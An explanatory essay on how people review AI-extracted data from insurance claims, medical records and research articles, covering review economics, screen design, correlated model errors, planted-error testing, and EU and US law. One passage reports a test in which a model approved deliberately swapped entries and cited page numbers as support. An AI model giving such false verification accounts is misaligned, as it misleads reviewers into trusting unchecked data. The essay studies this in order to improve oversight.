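Thresholds in use are often far lower. The prototype for insurance claims by Lieberthal and colleagues sends values to manual review when the model's confidence is below 0.7. Between 0.70 and 0.85, its output agreed with experts about 85% of the time. If the other 15% were errors that cost $400 each, a $1.50 check would save $46 on average. The agreement rate comes from 20 synthetic claims, and disagreeing with an expert isn't always an error, but the true error rate would have to be far lower before checking stopped saving money.

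Ranking fields by expected loss can reverse the order in which a clerk would see them. The confidence scores and losses below are invented, apart from the amounts in Brandt's policy:

| Field | Confidence | Loss if wrong | Expected saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's name | 85% | $5 | $0.58 |
| Last day of work | 98% | $107 (one day's benefit) | $1.65 |
| Monthly benefit | 99% | $1,200 ($100 a month for a year) | $9.24 |
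| Policy start date | 99.8% | $38,400 (a year's benefit) | $59.14 |

If fields were sent for review in order of confidence, lowest first, the clerk would check the hospital's name first and the policy start date last. Ranking fields by the expected saving from checking them would put the start date first and leave out the hospital's name, which isn't worth checking.

The loss from an error can also depend on the value itself. A small error in a date, for example, matters most near a cut-off. Software can rerun the policy's rules with nearby dates and send the field to a person if the outcome changes.

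The formula has a weakness when confidence is very high, because it ignores overcorrection. If reviewers wrongly change a share *o* of correct values, and those errors cost just as much, the condition becomes

((1 − p)d − po) × L > c

With *o* at 2%, the limit in the $400 example falls from 99.5% to 97.0%. Above 97.5%, even a free check would do more harm than good. Checking the policy start date in the table would be harmful unless clerks changed fewer than about one correct date in 650. Clerks should be able to achieve that with a typed date on a clear schedule, but the insurer would be wise to have any change to such a field confirmed before it takes effect.

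*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule from a fixed error rate after review and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields whose errors have different consequences. The paper is purely theoretical, but the conclusion follows from the arithmetic.

A bigger practical difficulty is that the cost rule needs *p* to be a real probability, whereas the threshold rule only needs scores that put fields in roughly the right order. Under the cost rule, values scored at 99% must be right 99% of the time, and few scores are close to that accurate. ExtractConf's scores were off by about 20 percentage points on average before Kumar adjusted them against known answers, and by about three points afterwards. A score with an error of three points can't distinguish 99% from 99.8%.

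It is therefore simpler to always check the fields that decide a claim, whatever their scores. Brandt's claim has six, so checking them at $1.50 each would cost $9, compared with $60 for all 40 fields. The real cost would probably be lower, because the clerk opens the file only once. The clerk can then use the scores to choose which of the other 34 fields to check.

Earlier treatment is one of the six, and checking a null there means reading the whole three-page discharge summary. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the null is wrong, the clerk would notice the omission only 30% of the time, and the loss is again $38,400. Reading the summary would then save about $346 on average, far more than it costs.

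### Whose loss counts

All of this depends on *L*, which the insurer and the claimant would often value very differently. If the software misreads the policy start date and the insurer refuses Brandt's claim, he loses up to $38,400 in the first year. The insurer keeps that money and may only have to deal with a complaint. If a complaint costs it $300, the expected saving from checking the date falls from $59 to $0.46, which is less than the check costs. If Brandt complained and won, he would eventually get his money, but he might have gone months without an income.

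The missed physiotherapy, by contrast, costs the insurer rather than Brandt. An insurer that counted only its own losses would check the nulls that lead to payments and pass the misreadings that lead to refusals. Its selective risk could be very low while most of the remaining errors went against claimants. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the formula would include only the insurer's costs.

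Lonkar's framework leaves the choice of loss to "business, control, and risk owners", a list that omits the people the documents are about. A simple correction would be to set *L* to the larger of the organisation's loss and that person's loss. This would send more fields to review, but the added fields would mostly be ones that can cause a wrong refusal, and a claim like Brandt's has few of those.

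In law and medicine, the loss from an error often can't be expressed in dollars. In such cases, Lonkar suggests grading fields by severity, based on how an organisation will use the value. A date gets a moderate grade in a search index but the top grade if it sets a filing deadline. A medication dose might need no check in a count of patients taking a drug, but always need one in the record a doctor prescribes from. Lonkar also proposes a separate error limit for each critical type of field, so that thousands of correct hospital names can't make up for a few wrong doses.

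An auditor could rerun claims with corrected values and compare how many of the changed outcomes had originally favoured the insurer and how many the claimant. This could show whose losses the insurer considered when choosing which fields to check. A large imbalance might have an innocent cause, such as a form that the software tends to misread in one direction. But the insurer would have to look for that cause, and it would have no reason to if it saw only an overall error rate.

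## How review is organised: screens, second readers and second models

Once an insurer has chosen which fields to check, it has to decide what the reviewer sees, in what order, and whether a second person or model also reads the document. Most workflows use one of four arrangements, and an insurer can use different arrangements for different fields in the same claim.

| Arrangement | Human work per file | Catches best | Tends to miss |
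|---|---|---|---|
| A person corrects machine output beside its source | Checking each value | Garbled or invented values | Facts the model left out |
| A person and a model read independently, then someone compares | A full reading, plus resolving differences | Errors that only one of them made | Errors that both made |
| A person extracts first, then a model checks | A full reading, plus answering the model's objections | Facts the person overlooked | Wrong values that the model approves |
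| A second model checks the first | Only the flagged values | Invented or altered values | Omissions, and errors that both models make |

### Correcting machine output beside its source

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the first arrangement at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. The 38 patients had a median of 279 clinical notes each, so the material resembles a long claim file. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each extracted data for 20 patients, ten by hand and ten by correcting the output of MedGemma 3, an open model from Google that ran on the hospital's own computers. For each value, the screen showed a timeline of the notes it came from, and one click opened the full note with the relevant passage highlighted.

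With the model's help, the clinicians matched the reference standard on 185 of 207 values (89%), compared with 142 of 207 (68%) by hand. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. Clinicians saved the most time when they had to search. They needed 13 seconds instead of 65 for the date of diagnosis, but the time for smoking history barely changed.

The model alone scored 69.3% and the model with clinicians scored 89%, but the two figures cover different variables. The 69.3% is an average over 12 variables. Three of them count as zero because the model returned nothing for them, and the other nine averaged about 92%. The 89% excludes variables that were rare or had missing data. The study therefore can't show how many of the model's errors the clinicians caught.

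The sample is small. The 207 values in each condition came from 40 chart readings by the same four people, so one careless reader could have shifted the result noticeably. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 10 to 32 percentage points, and it treats the values as independent. The researchers also left out the patients with the most and the fewest notes, so the study doesn't cover the longest records, where help with searching might matter most.

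Another weakness is that a single clinician produced the reference standard. The study's readers agreed with one another on only 70% of values. When they did agree, the reference standard matched them 81% of the time according to one passage of the paper, and every time according to another. Random mistakes in the reference standard would lower both scores and narrow the gap, so they can't easily explain an advantage of about 21 points. It would be more worrying if the reference clinician and the model had interpreted an ambiguous field the same way, because then anyone who accepted the model's answer would score well.

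Some disagreement between reviewers is normal. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, two people checked the same output from three 2024 models for errors. They agreed on 90% to 96% of cells containing background facts, but on only 76% to 87% of cells containing study outcomes.

The Mount Sinai screen also had a serious gap. If the model missed a value, clinicians saw nothing to check and could not add it. The examiner of Brandt's claim would never learn from such a screen that a field for earlier treatment existed. An insurer should at least show empty fields and let reviewers fill them in.

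Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran a much larger comparison, on research articles. For six systematic reviews already under way, people extracted 9,341 values from 63 studies by hand. In parallel, Claude models from 2023 and 2024 extracted the data and a person verified the output. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced a value then judged the results:

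| | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect extractions, including missed values | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Almost everything either method returned was right, and missed values were the most common error in both. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently.

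The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The published intervals extend only about 0.6 points either side of each figure, but they treat all 9,341 values as independent, even though about 148 came from each study. If errors clustered as much as they did in the audit of AI scribes, the intervals would extend about two points either side. On the other hand, the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the reference standard as "enhanced human data extraction". Because that standard started from human work, it may have slightly favoured the human-only method. The safest conclusion is that assistance saved time without making the data worse.

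Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, report a similar pattern. With assistance, accuracy was 85% rather than 80%, and the work took 27% less time. Only two researchers did that extraction task, so the result adds little evidence.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which reviewers accepted many wrong values. Those experiments measured reviewers against a perfect record, whereas these studies compare them with people working by hand, who also make many errors. A poor reviewer with a fairly good model can therefore leave fewer errors than a careful person working alone. Suppose a model gets 10% of values wrong, and a reviewer catches only 31% of those errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct values. About 8.7% of values would still be wrong after review, less than the 11% in Gartlehner and colleagues'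 human-only group.

The advantage is likely to be smaller for short documents. A clinician with 279 notes to search may stop after finding a plausible value, so a model that has already searched all of them helps a great deal. Brandt's claim is only about six pages long, and a clerk can read all of it.

Assistance may also change which errors remain. Four people working by hand will overlook different things, but a model that doesn't recognise a certain phrase may miss it in every file, and reviewers who rely on the model will miss it too. An insurer could therefore make fewer errors overall but more that affect the same kind of claimant.

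### What the reviewer sees first

A screen can show reviewers the extracted value, the passage it came from, the model's reasoning, its confidence, or any combination of these. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested such combinations at Google DeepMind. Paid online raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this work. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

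One group of raters saw the search results and quotations but not the assistant's verdict. When the verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct 84% to 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they had no significant advantage over unaided raters.

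An extraction screen could use the same idea by highlighting a passage and leaving the field empty. For Brandt's monthly benefit, the clerk would see the right row of the policy schedule highlighted and type $3,200. If the model had misread the amount as $8,200, the clerk would never see that figure, and the software could flag that it differed from the clerk's entry.

Highlighting works less well when the model has picked the wrong passage. If the screen highlights the hospital admission date, a hurried clerk may type it into the field for the last day of work. When the model returns null, there is no passage to highlight. Checking a sentence against the web is also a different task from copying a value, so the size of the benefit may differ for extraction.

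The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than no help. Claims clerks do the same task every day, so they are probably more like the practised raters. Highlighting would still save them from searching through a long file, but the insurer shouldn't expect it to keep improving their accuracy.

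Reviewers' decisions also depend on when they see the machine's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department at Columbia (DBMI), describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. They deferred to it more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Physicians otherwise resisted the tool's mistakes fairly well, but they also deferred more when its explanation came first.

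A model's answer can more easily sway someone judging a skin lesion than someone reading a typed date. An insurer can therefore probably show a clerk the extracted policy number straight away, which saves some typing. For a field that takes more judgement, such as "pre-existing condition, yes or no", it would be wiser to have the examiner read the medical history and record an answer before seeing the model's.

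### Reading independently, then comparing

A reviewer who cannot see the machine's answers for a whole file gives a fully independent reading. Researchers who compile systematic reviews have long used two independent human readers. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model do one of the readings. The second person would then only resolve differences between the model and the first person.

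One study tested two tools from 2024, Elicit and ChatGPT, on 30 articles that two people had already read. Each tool extracted 90 items. Elicit made errors on ten and ChatGPT on 14, but both failed on only four items, and they made the same error on only one of those. Comparing their answers would therefore have exposed 19 of the 20 items on which at least one tool was wrong. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* also supports using a model as a second reader, with 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers and a 5.2% error rate for the model.

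Suppose a clerk and a model at an insurer independently read 1,000 values and each misread 50, with ten errors in common. Comparing their readings misses those ten but reveals the other 80, which someone then has to resolve. If the clerk instead corrected the model's output, catching 77% of its errors and changing 2% of its correct values, about 31 errors would remain. Independent reading therefore leaves fewer errors as long as the person resolving the differences makes fewer than about 20 mistakes.

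The main drawback is that a person has to read the whole file. If the Mount Sinai times applied, that would add 5.8 minutes, or about $3.50 at $36 an hour, not counting the time to resolve differences. An insurer could limit the cost by having clerks enter only the six deciding fields independently and correct the other 34 on the screen.

Resolving differences can also take longer than expected. Gartlehner and colleagues' two methods agreed on only 77.2% of values, which leaves about 2,130 differences. Errors can explain at most 20 percentage points of the 22.8-point gap, so both answers were acceptable in at least a few hundred cases. *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026) shows how many such differences can come from wording. Four models extracted details of 67 brain-stimulation trials from a public registry. Their answers for the target region matched in only 48.6% of comparisons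 by exact wording, but in 97.0% by meaning. Software that compares text literally would send a person hundreds of differences like "L4/L5 disc herniation" and "herniated lumbar disc".

The person resolving a real difference may also defer to whichever source they trust more. Hiding the source of each answer can help prevent this. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, two senior oncologists reviewed the cases where the best model disagreed with human readers, without knowing which answer came from the model. An insurer's software could do the same by showing the two values unlabelled beside the page.

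### A person first, with the model as second reader

Some teams still extract the data themselves and use the model only as a final check. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a systematic review from November 2026, two people extracted the data independently and only then cross-checked it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This protects their judgement from the model's influence but saves no reading time.

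The model may also find facts that people overlooked. The best evidence is from prostate cancer records in Tübingen, where a small model found assessment dates that staff had left out of the database. Nachbar and colleagues report that the model took an average of 16 seconds per note. An insurer could therefore run this check on every file and involve a person only when the model found something new.

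That model extracted the data afresh. Checking a person's values is a different task, and in one test a model did it badly. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ten documents and the data a person had extracted from them. They had planted errors, including wrong publication dates, random sentences, and entries swapped between columns and between rows. The model found two of the 39 errors, one wrong date and one random sentence. It approved all the swapped entries and cited page numbers to support them.

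A reviewer who saw those page numbers would reasonably have assumed the model had checked the pages. A page reference is useful only if someone can open the page and see the value there. An approval that cites an invented page is worse than no check because it discourages people from looking.

The model also suggested many pointless changes. When the researchers gave it the original data, without planted errors, it suggested 53 changes, of which they judged only 12 potentially useful. Most of the others repeated what was already in the data. An adjuster who gets three useless suggestions for every useful one will soon stop reading them carefully, or may change a correct value because the model suggested it.

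This was a small test of one old model, and the researchers deliberately used simple instructions and uploaded five documents at a time. A current model checking one claim at a time would probably do better. The insurer can avoid much of the problem by never showing the model the person's answer. If the model has to return its own value, ordinary software can compare it with the person's, and swapped rows will appear as differences.

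### A second model checking the first

Using a second model instead of a person costs little enough that every value can be checked. This can work well against invented values, because two models seldom produce the same one. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review article, describes an earlier study in which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same data. Accepting only the answers on which they agreed reduced the rate of invented values from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

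Omissions are much harder for a second model to find. Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a correct note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202. A model then scored each note against the transcript of the consultation. The researchers counted how often it scored the flawed copy below the correct one. Guessing would achieve this 50% of the time.

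Across eight versions of the judge, the results were 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but 50% to 63% for omissions. In practice, a judge is given one note and no correct copy for comparison. Under those conditions, none of the eight versions flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes. Rewording the instructions, combining the answers from eight runs, and optimising the prompt with software all failed to produce a usable detector.

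Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are hard for a judge to catch because they leave no text to examine. A judge can check an altered dose against the transcript, but "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look up. They therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether the note contained each one. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to do both steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost.

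Giving the judge the list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate answer for each fact instead of one score for the whole note. The better method still missed almost two-thirds of the omissions, and it caught only four of the 57 omissions where another part of the note restated the missing fact.

Most of these judges ran without extra reasoning time, though more reasoning improved some of them. A judge from another model family also did somewhat better on single notes. Newer models may narrow the gap, but the physicians in the planted-error study discussed earlier caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a model judge cannot simply replace a human one.

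Document extraction has an advantage here because the schema already lists what to look for. The insurer can ask a second model to list every treatment mentioned in the discharge summary, with dates, without showing it Brandt's record or asking whether that record is complete. Software can then compare the list with the record, where the field for earlier treatment is null. This task is much narrower than finding everything that matters in a consultation, so the second model may catch a larger share of errors, but the insurer would have to test that on its own files.

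### Why a second model often repeats the error

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extract 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people, at a total cost of $3.22. Both models were fully right on 315 fields (82%).

The paper's main result is that at least one model was fully right on 95.1% of fields, but its own tables add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. The lower figure makes a second model look less useful. At least one model was less than fully right on 69 fields, and both were on 45 of those. GPT-5.2 was less than fully right on 56 fields and Gemini on 58, so if their errors had been independent, they would have coincided on only eight or nine fields.

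The two models gave the same answer on 342 fields, but 27 of those answers were incomplete in the same way. A team that reviewed only the disagreements would therefore have found at most 29 of GPT-5.2's 56 imperfect answers. Most of the errors were omissions of minor details, and the grading was strict, since an average without its range counted as incomplete. Still, a second model that catches about 50% of errors would be a weak replacement for a reviewer who catches 77% of simple misreadings.

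Models share errors partly because they read the same page. A smudged digit can mislead both, and if the scanner never captured page 3 of Brandt's discharge summary, neither model can find the physiotherapy. They may also interpret an ambiguous field the same way. If the schema doesn't say whether a day of paid sick leave counts as the last day worked, two models may both choose the more common interpretation.

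Similar training probably matters too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The design-effect formula that auditors use for several fields from one file gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), so the three judges provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

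Adding weaker models doesn't necessarily help. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with five small open ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right on 91.5% of cases, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the extra judges made so many errors.

A larger vote failed more clearly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is chance, because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. An amount can be misread in many more ways, so identical errors should be rarer unless something on the page makes a particular misreading likely.

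Buying the second model from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between companies as within one. This may explain why Helms Andersen and colleagues found so little overlap. Their tools dated from 2024 and seem to have processed documents differently, since ChatGPT's unshared errors were mostly in running text and Elicit's mostly in tables.

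A second reading is more useful if it uses a different input or task as well as a different model. One model could read the page image while the other works from OCR text, or one could fill in the schema while the other lists every date on the form and what it refers to. A simple rule can sometimes do better than either model. For example, the software can flag a last day of work that falls on or after the date of hospital admission, even when both models agree.

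### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An insurer can find out which arrangement works best on its own claims by planting known errors, as described earlier for measuring a catch rate, and randomly assigning clerks to different screens. It can't learn this from these studies or from its ordinary records, which don't include the errors that everyone missed.

Such a comparison needs a fairly large sample. Suppose clerks catch 77% of errors when they see the extracted value and 85% when they have to type their own first. The insurer would need about 370 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At one planted error per 100 values, each group would have to check about 37,000 values. The insurer should also record how long the clerks take, since a screen that helps them catch more errors may be slower to use.

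The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, as they did in the emissions experiment. If an insurer plants only swapped digits, which reviewers catch easily, it will overestimate how often they catch other errors, such as a date that belongs in another field.

Planting omissions takes more care. The insurer can blank a field that the model filled in correctly, but it has to make sure the same fact doesn't appear elsewhere in the claim record. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes 126 times, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rejected notes still contained the fact in some form or no longer read naturally. If a test used such notes, a reviewer could lose marks for missing an omission that wasn't there, or notice a real one only because the text looked odd.

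The insurer can test a second model with the same errors before relying on it. Stewart-Evans and colleagues' model at first described the human data as accurate, and the researchers discovered how little it was checking only after they planted errors. The insurer would need to repeat the test when it upgrades either model, redesigns the screen or hires many new clerks.

Planted errors can only test for mistakes that someone has thought of. They won't reveal, for example, that a hospital's scanner regularly pulls two sheets through together, because no reviewer's file contains the missing page. To find the fault, someone has to count the pages or ask the hospital for the original.

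## What the law requires of human review

Most laws on human review apply to the person who makes the final decision, and few cover the earlier step in which software reads the documents. An examiner could therefore obey nearly all of them and still decide Brandt's claim from a record that omits his physiotherapy. European Union law addresses extraction most directly, but mostly by exempting it.

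### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, including those built for listed sensitive uses. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly if the system supplies information for human decisions.

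Awareness is a weak remedy, since wrong recommendations seem to have misled even physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, or to show them the page a value came from. It requires verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

The Act's accuracy rules are closer to an error audit. Providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy and leaves much of the choice of metric to the provider. A provider might report only the system's accuracy per field, which can hide omissions and how many files contain errors.

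### Which uses are on the list

The two listed uses that matter most for document extraction are deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place the management of health insurance claims outside the list. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, is distinct from assessing risk or setting a price.

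Suppose Brandt lived in the EU and software read his discharge summary. If an insurer used the result to price a new policy, that use would probably be on the list, because the Commission counts accident and sickness cover as health insurance. A public authority's use of it to decide on a sickness benefit would also be on the list, but his own insurer's use of it to decide his claim would not.

This follows the wording of the list but does not reflect the possible harm well. Someone who is quoted too high a price can try another insurer, but Brandt can claim only from the insurer he has already paid. Disclosure review by law firms also seems to fall outside the list, since the entry on justice covers systems that assist judicial authorities or are used in alternative dispute resolution.

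### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

Even a system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it meets one of four conditions and doesn't profile people. One condition is that it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The explanatory text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, gives as its first example a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which is almost a definition of document extraction. Another condition covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing and searching files.

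The argument for the exemption is that reading a page is different from judging a person. Copying Brandt's last day of work from a form takes no discretion, and anyone with the form can check the result. Clerks did this work for decades and made errors too. If every such tool counted as high-risk, a benefits office would have to meet testing, documentation and logging requirements for software that mainly saves typing.

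Critics can reply that a misread value may decide the outcome. Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence on a decision if it doesn't affect the decision's substance and, through it, the outcome. Correct extraction arguably meets this test because the facts on the page determine the result, but incorrect extraction can fail it, for example when a misread policy start date is the only reason for a refusal. The exemption classifies extraction by the effect it has when it is accurate, although people need protection mainly from its errors.

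The Commission's draft partly addresses this problem. If a provider attaches an exempt reading module to a module that recommends decisions, the reading module loses its exemption, because the Commission would assess the two as one system. A procedural tool linked to a high-risk system stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" how someone examines an individual case.

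Read literally, that condition would exclude much of the extraction in benefits offices, because its purpose is to structure the facts of individual cases. Yet the Commission also exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, and a chatbot that answers factual questions about an applicant. A summary of someone's medical reports seems bound to feed into the examination of their case.

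Both of these exemptions depend on human review. In the first example, the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But Article 14, which is meant to make such review effective, doesn't apply to an exempt system, so the provider has no duty under that article to help the official check the summary or resist automation bias. The European Commission warns that a provider can't escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement, but its example includes no test of whether officials open the reports.

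The wording of a schema could also affect a system's legal status. The Commission doesn't consider a task narrow and procedural if it involves value judgements, such as labelling material "useful" or "less useful". Extracting the date of earlier back treatment would probably qualify for the exemption, while filling in a field for "pre-existing condition, yes or no" might not.

Confidence scores are harder to classify. The Commission rejects the exemption for systems that score or rank input data. A confidence score rates the software's reading rather than the applicant's evidence, but it may determine which evidence a person looks at. A provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the exemption applies.

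Providers judge for themselves whether they are exempt. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the registration requirement but simplified it.

### What applies now

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated that month.

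Systems already in use when the duties begin can stay in use, and providers can keep selling the same product, unless its design changes significantly. Extraction products may replace their underlying language model several times a year, so whether this rule covers them will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the Commission gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

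The European Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft guidelines came out on 19 May 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

Article 4 already covers exempt extraction tools. It requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the July amendment, they had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy. Now they must take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An insurer could probably comply by offering its clerks a short course, without checking whether they catch more errors afterwards.

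### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, is stricter about preparatory steps. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), its Article 22 restricts decisions that concern an individual, rest solely on automated processing, and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter for health data, which a claim like Brandt's contains throughout.

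The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to meet their payments, and a bank used the score when deciding whether to lend. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would be a mere "preparatory act".

The Court of Justice rejected that view because it would leave a gap in legal protection. A low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", according to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that supply such scores. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition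 in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

A company that supplies extracted data could be in a position similar to SCHUFA's. If examiners decide claims from the extracted record without opening the documents, a wrong policy start date could lead to a refusal as reliably as a low credit score did. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, while an extracted date is a fact to which the examiner still has to apply the policy. A court would probably extend the judgment more readily to a field such as "pre-existing condition" than to a date. If software both reads the claim and refuses it, a court would not need to extend the judgment, because the whole decision is automated.

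The GDPR also gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data and to have inaccurate data corrected. Brandt could request a copy and compare the insurer's 40 values with his own papers. This would be a good way to check whether a refusal was wrong, but he would be unlikely to think of it unless the insurer had already refused him.

### Medical denials in the United States

American rules mostly specify who may refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review the software's performance to improve its accuracy and reliability.

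SB 1120 applies to extraction to some extent, because a clinician who has to consider the patient's history needs an accurate record of it. But it doesn't specify whether the clinician must open the records or may rely on data that software extracted from them. A conscientious physician could therefore still refuse treatment because the software missed a note.

Later state laws have similar gaps. Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, prohibits automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part, but allows their use for administrative support. An insurer could argue that reading records is administrative support, much as a European provider could call it a procedural task. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally, without relying solely on recommendations from another source. A director who relied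 on an extracted record might still comply, because a list of dates and diagnoses isn't a recommendation.

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for people entitled to Medicare. Under federal rules, before a plan refuses care as not medically necessary, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. The plan must also consider the individual patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Medicare's 2024 guidance allowed plans to use algorithms as long as they met these requirements. Requiring plans to consider clinical notes makes the rules stronger than requiring only a doctor's approval, but the reviewer could still receive the notes as a summary.

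### Insurance supervisors

The medical-necessity laws wouldn't help Brandt, whose claim is for lost wages rather than treatment. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, adopted a more general model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Many states have since issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme to govern their AI, including testing, internal controls and oversight of outside vendors. It covers claims as well as pricing and underwriting, so it can apply to extraction.

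The bulletin allows insurers to match their controls to the risk, and one factor is how much people are involved in the final decision. An insurer might justify light controls on extraction by pointing to the examiner who decides the claim. This is reasonable only if the examiner checks the documents and not just the extracted values.

The association has also drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires for examining insurers, which regulators planned to pilot in 2026. The questionnaires cover what AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, and what data goes into the riskier systems. If examiners added a question about error rates for each type of field, they could obtain figures that insurers rarely publish.

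### Lawyers and medical software

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Managers need to set policies and make sure staff are trained. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

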